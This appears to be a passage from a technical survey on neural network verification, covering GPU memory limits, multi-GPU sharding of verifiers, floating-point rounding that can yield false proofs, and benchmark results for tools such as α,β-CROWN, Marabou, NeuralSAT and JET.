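Methods that carry linear bounds forward from the input face a different limit. According to Marzari and colleagues, interval arithmetic needs 2m numbers for a layer of m neurons, but linear bounds in terms of the k inputs need 2mk. For ACAS Xu, with 50 neurons per layer and five inputs, this is 500 numbers. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, the same layer would need about 307,000. Their program also checks a whole level of the search tree at once, so its memory use can double from one level to the next.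 It therefore writes partial results to disk, which Marzari and colleagues give as the main reason why counting violations took 4.5 to 12 hours on three ACAS Xu networks.

### Spreading a verifier over two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease the memory limit with two techniques used to train large models. Both techniques divide the network between GPUs. Their tests used two Nvidia A40 cards with 48 GB of memory each.

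Tensor parallelism gives each card half of every weight matrix and half of the matching bound coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per card. Computing tight limits for neurons inside the divided layers would require the cards to exchange data at every step, so the program uses interval arithmetic there instead. The resulting bounds were all sound. They were practically unchanged on a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but moved by up to 5.6 with four layers. With six layers they moved by up to 792, which almost certainly makes them too loose to prove anything.

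The other technique, called fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. For each layer, the cards assemble the full matrix, use it and delete it. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. On networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34% to 39% when the verifier computed one round of bounds without splitting.

The memory saving from dividing the weights across cards disappeared during branch and bound. On the MNIST network with a batch of 4,096, the divided version used 1,541 MB on each card, compared with 1,537 MB for the single-card version. On a large CIFAR-100 residual network, the weights took about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB, so dividing the weights made almost no difference. An early test showed a 27-fold advantage for the divided version, but the workloads were unequal because only the single-card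 version could enlarge its batch automatically.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. For branch and bound, it is simpler to give each GPU its own share of the subproblems, since the memory for slopes grows with the batch. This wouldn't help at the start of a run, when there is only one problem to bound. On the large residual network, the slopes took up 4 GB at that stage, and the verifier proved the property without splitting.

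### How rounding can produce a false proof

PyTorch uses 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. Switching to 64 bits doubles the memory needed for every slope and limit, which halves the batch size, and 64-bit arithmetic is also far slower on consumer GPUs. Precision affects soundness because a computed bound is a long sum of rounded numbers.

Suppose the last step in computing a lower bound on f adds 1,000, −0.00002 and −1,000. The true sum is −0.00002, so the bound doesn't prove f ≥ 0. Near 1,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so the first addition gives 999.99998, which rounds to 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0, and the verifier wrongly reports that it has proved the property. Adding the numbers in another order, 1,000 − 1,000 − 0.00002, gives the correct negative result. With 64-bit numbers, the spacing near 1,000 is about 10⁻¹³, which makes such errors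 much rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Directed rounding solves the problem. A program that rounds every step of a lower bound down gets 999.99994 from the first addition and a final bound of −0.00006, which is slightly too low but sound. PyTorch has no setting for directed rounding, so a verifier built on it needs its own arithmetic code to round this way. GPUs themselves support directed rounding, as GPUPoly showed in 2021 with its hand-written matrix multiplication. Verifier developers who used PyTorch gained automatic differentiation and fast convolutions but lost control over rounding.

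### JET and the SAT-ReLU tests

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested whether this matters in practice. They used SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 competition. Its networks encode logic formulas, so the correct answers are known. They picked nine of the benchmark's 100 problems, three each of small, medium and large size. They gave each verifier five minutes per problem and turned off the attack programs that usually look for counterexamples first.

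| Verifier | Processor | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT, with directed rounding | CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs on two small problems, for which NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET all found counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave more wrong answers on the CPU than on the GPU, which is consistent with the weakness coming from ordinary rounding rather than from the GPU.

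Rounding is a plausible cause, but a programming error or a tolerance setting could produce the same result. Comparing PyRAT's two versions doesn't settle the question, because the CPU version, which uses directed rounding, made no mistakes but ran out of time on both of the problems that the GPU version got wrong. Tsao and Talbot blame the CPU version's slowness on frequent switching between rounding modes.

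The test also turned off the attacks, which guard against false proofs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT answered every SAT-ReLU problem correctly with attacks on and their competition settings, which include a mixed-integer solver. With attacks on, a false proof reaches the user only if the attack misses a counterexample. That is most likely when counterexamples are rare, which is also when a proof is most valuable.

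JET is Tsao and Talbot's own program, a constraint solver that runs on a GPU and uses directed rounding throughout. It stores an interval for every neuron and narrows the intervals both forward from the input and backward from the output. The backward direction helps, for example, when the program searches the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for an input with f ≤ −0.1. The second ReLU must be at least 0.1 and the first at most 0.9, so x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ReLUs are now at least 0.1, so the second must be at least 0.2 and the first at most 0.8. The interval for x shrinks by 0.1 at each end in every round and is empty after six rounds, so no such input exists. Without splitting, the linear program could only prove f ≥ −0.5 on this network.

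If narrowing stalls, JET splits the input box and tests the midpoint of each piece. Intervals are still loose on larger networks, and splitting the input scales badly with the number of inputs. JET timed out on every medium and large problem. Its only two answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. It completed no proofs, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well JET's directed rounding protects them.

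### Solvers, exact arithmetic and checking afterwards

Solver-based verifiers have rounding problems too. Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi a system of six equations with sines and cosines, unrelated to neural networks, and compared its answer with that of IBEX, a solver that returns intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals. The differences were only about 10⁻¹⁴, far smaller than the constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ that Gurobi accepts by default. Still, Gurobi's answers are approximate by design, so moving from propagation to a commercial solver doesn't give a rigorous proof.

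Tsao and Talbot cite *SoundnessBench*, a 2024 benchmark for detecting false proofs, as evidence of possible errors in Marabou, although Marabou made none in their own test. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, who worked on the GPU verifier β-CROWN, also helped write *SoundnessBench*.

Exact arithmetic would remove rounding by storing every number as a fraction. A 32-bit weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, so each multiplication by a weight or slope can add 24 digits to the result. After six layers, the fractions would be hundreds of digits long. GPUs have no fast operations for such numbers, and a complete search in exact arithmetic would be very slow.

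However, a verifier doesn't need exact arithmetic for the search. Poorly chosen slopes and multipliers only loosen a bound, so a GPU can look for good values with ordinary rounding, and a separate program can recompute each final bound once with directed rounding or fractions. On the Base network, β-CROWN explored about 208,000 branches per property, about half of them final subproblems. Storing one 32-bit slope per neuron for each final subproblem takes about 1.3 GB. The check needs one backward pass per final subproblem, compared with the 20 gradient steps of the search, plus one careful computation of the limits on the hidden neurons. It would have to run outside PyTorch's standard matrix code but would leave the batched search unchanged.
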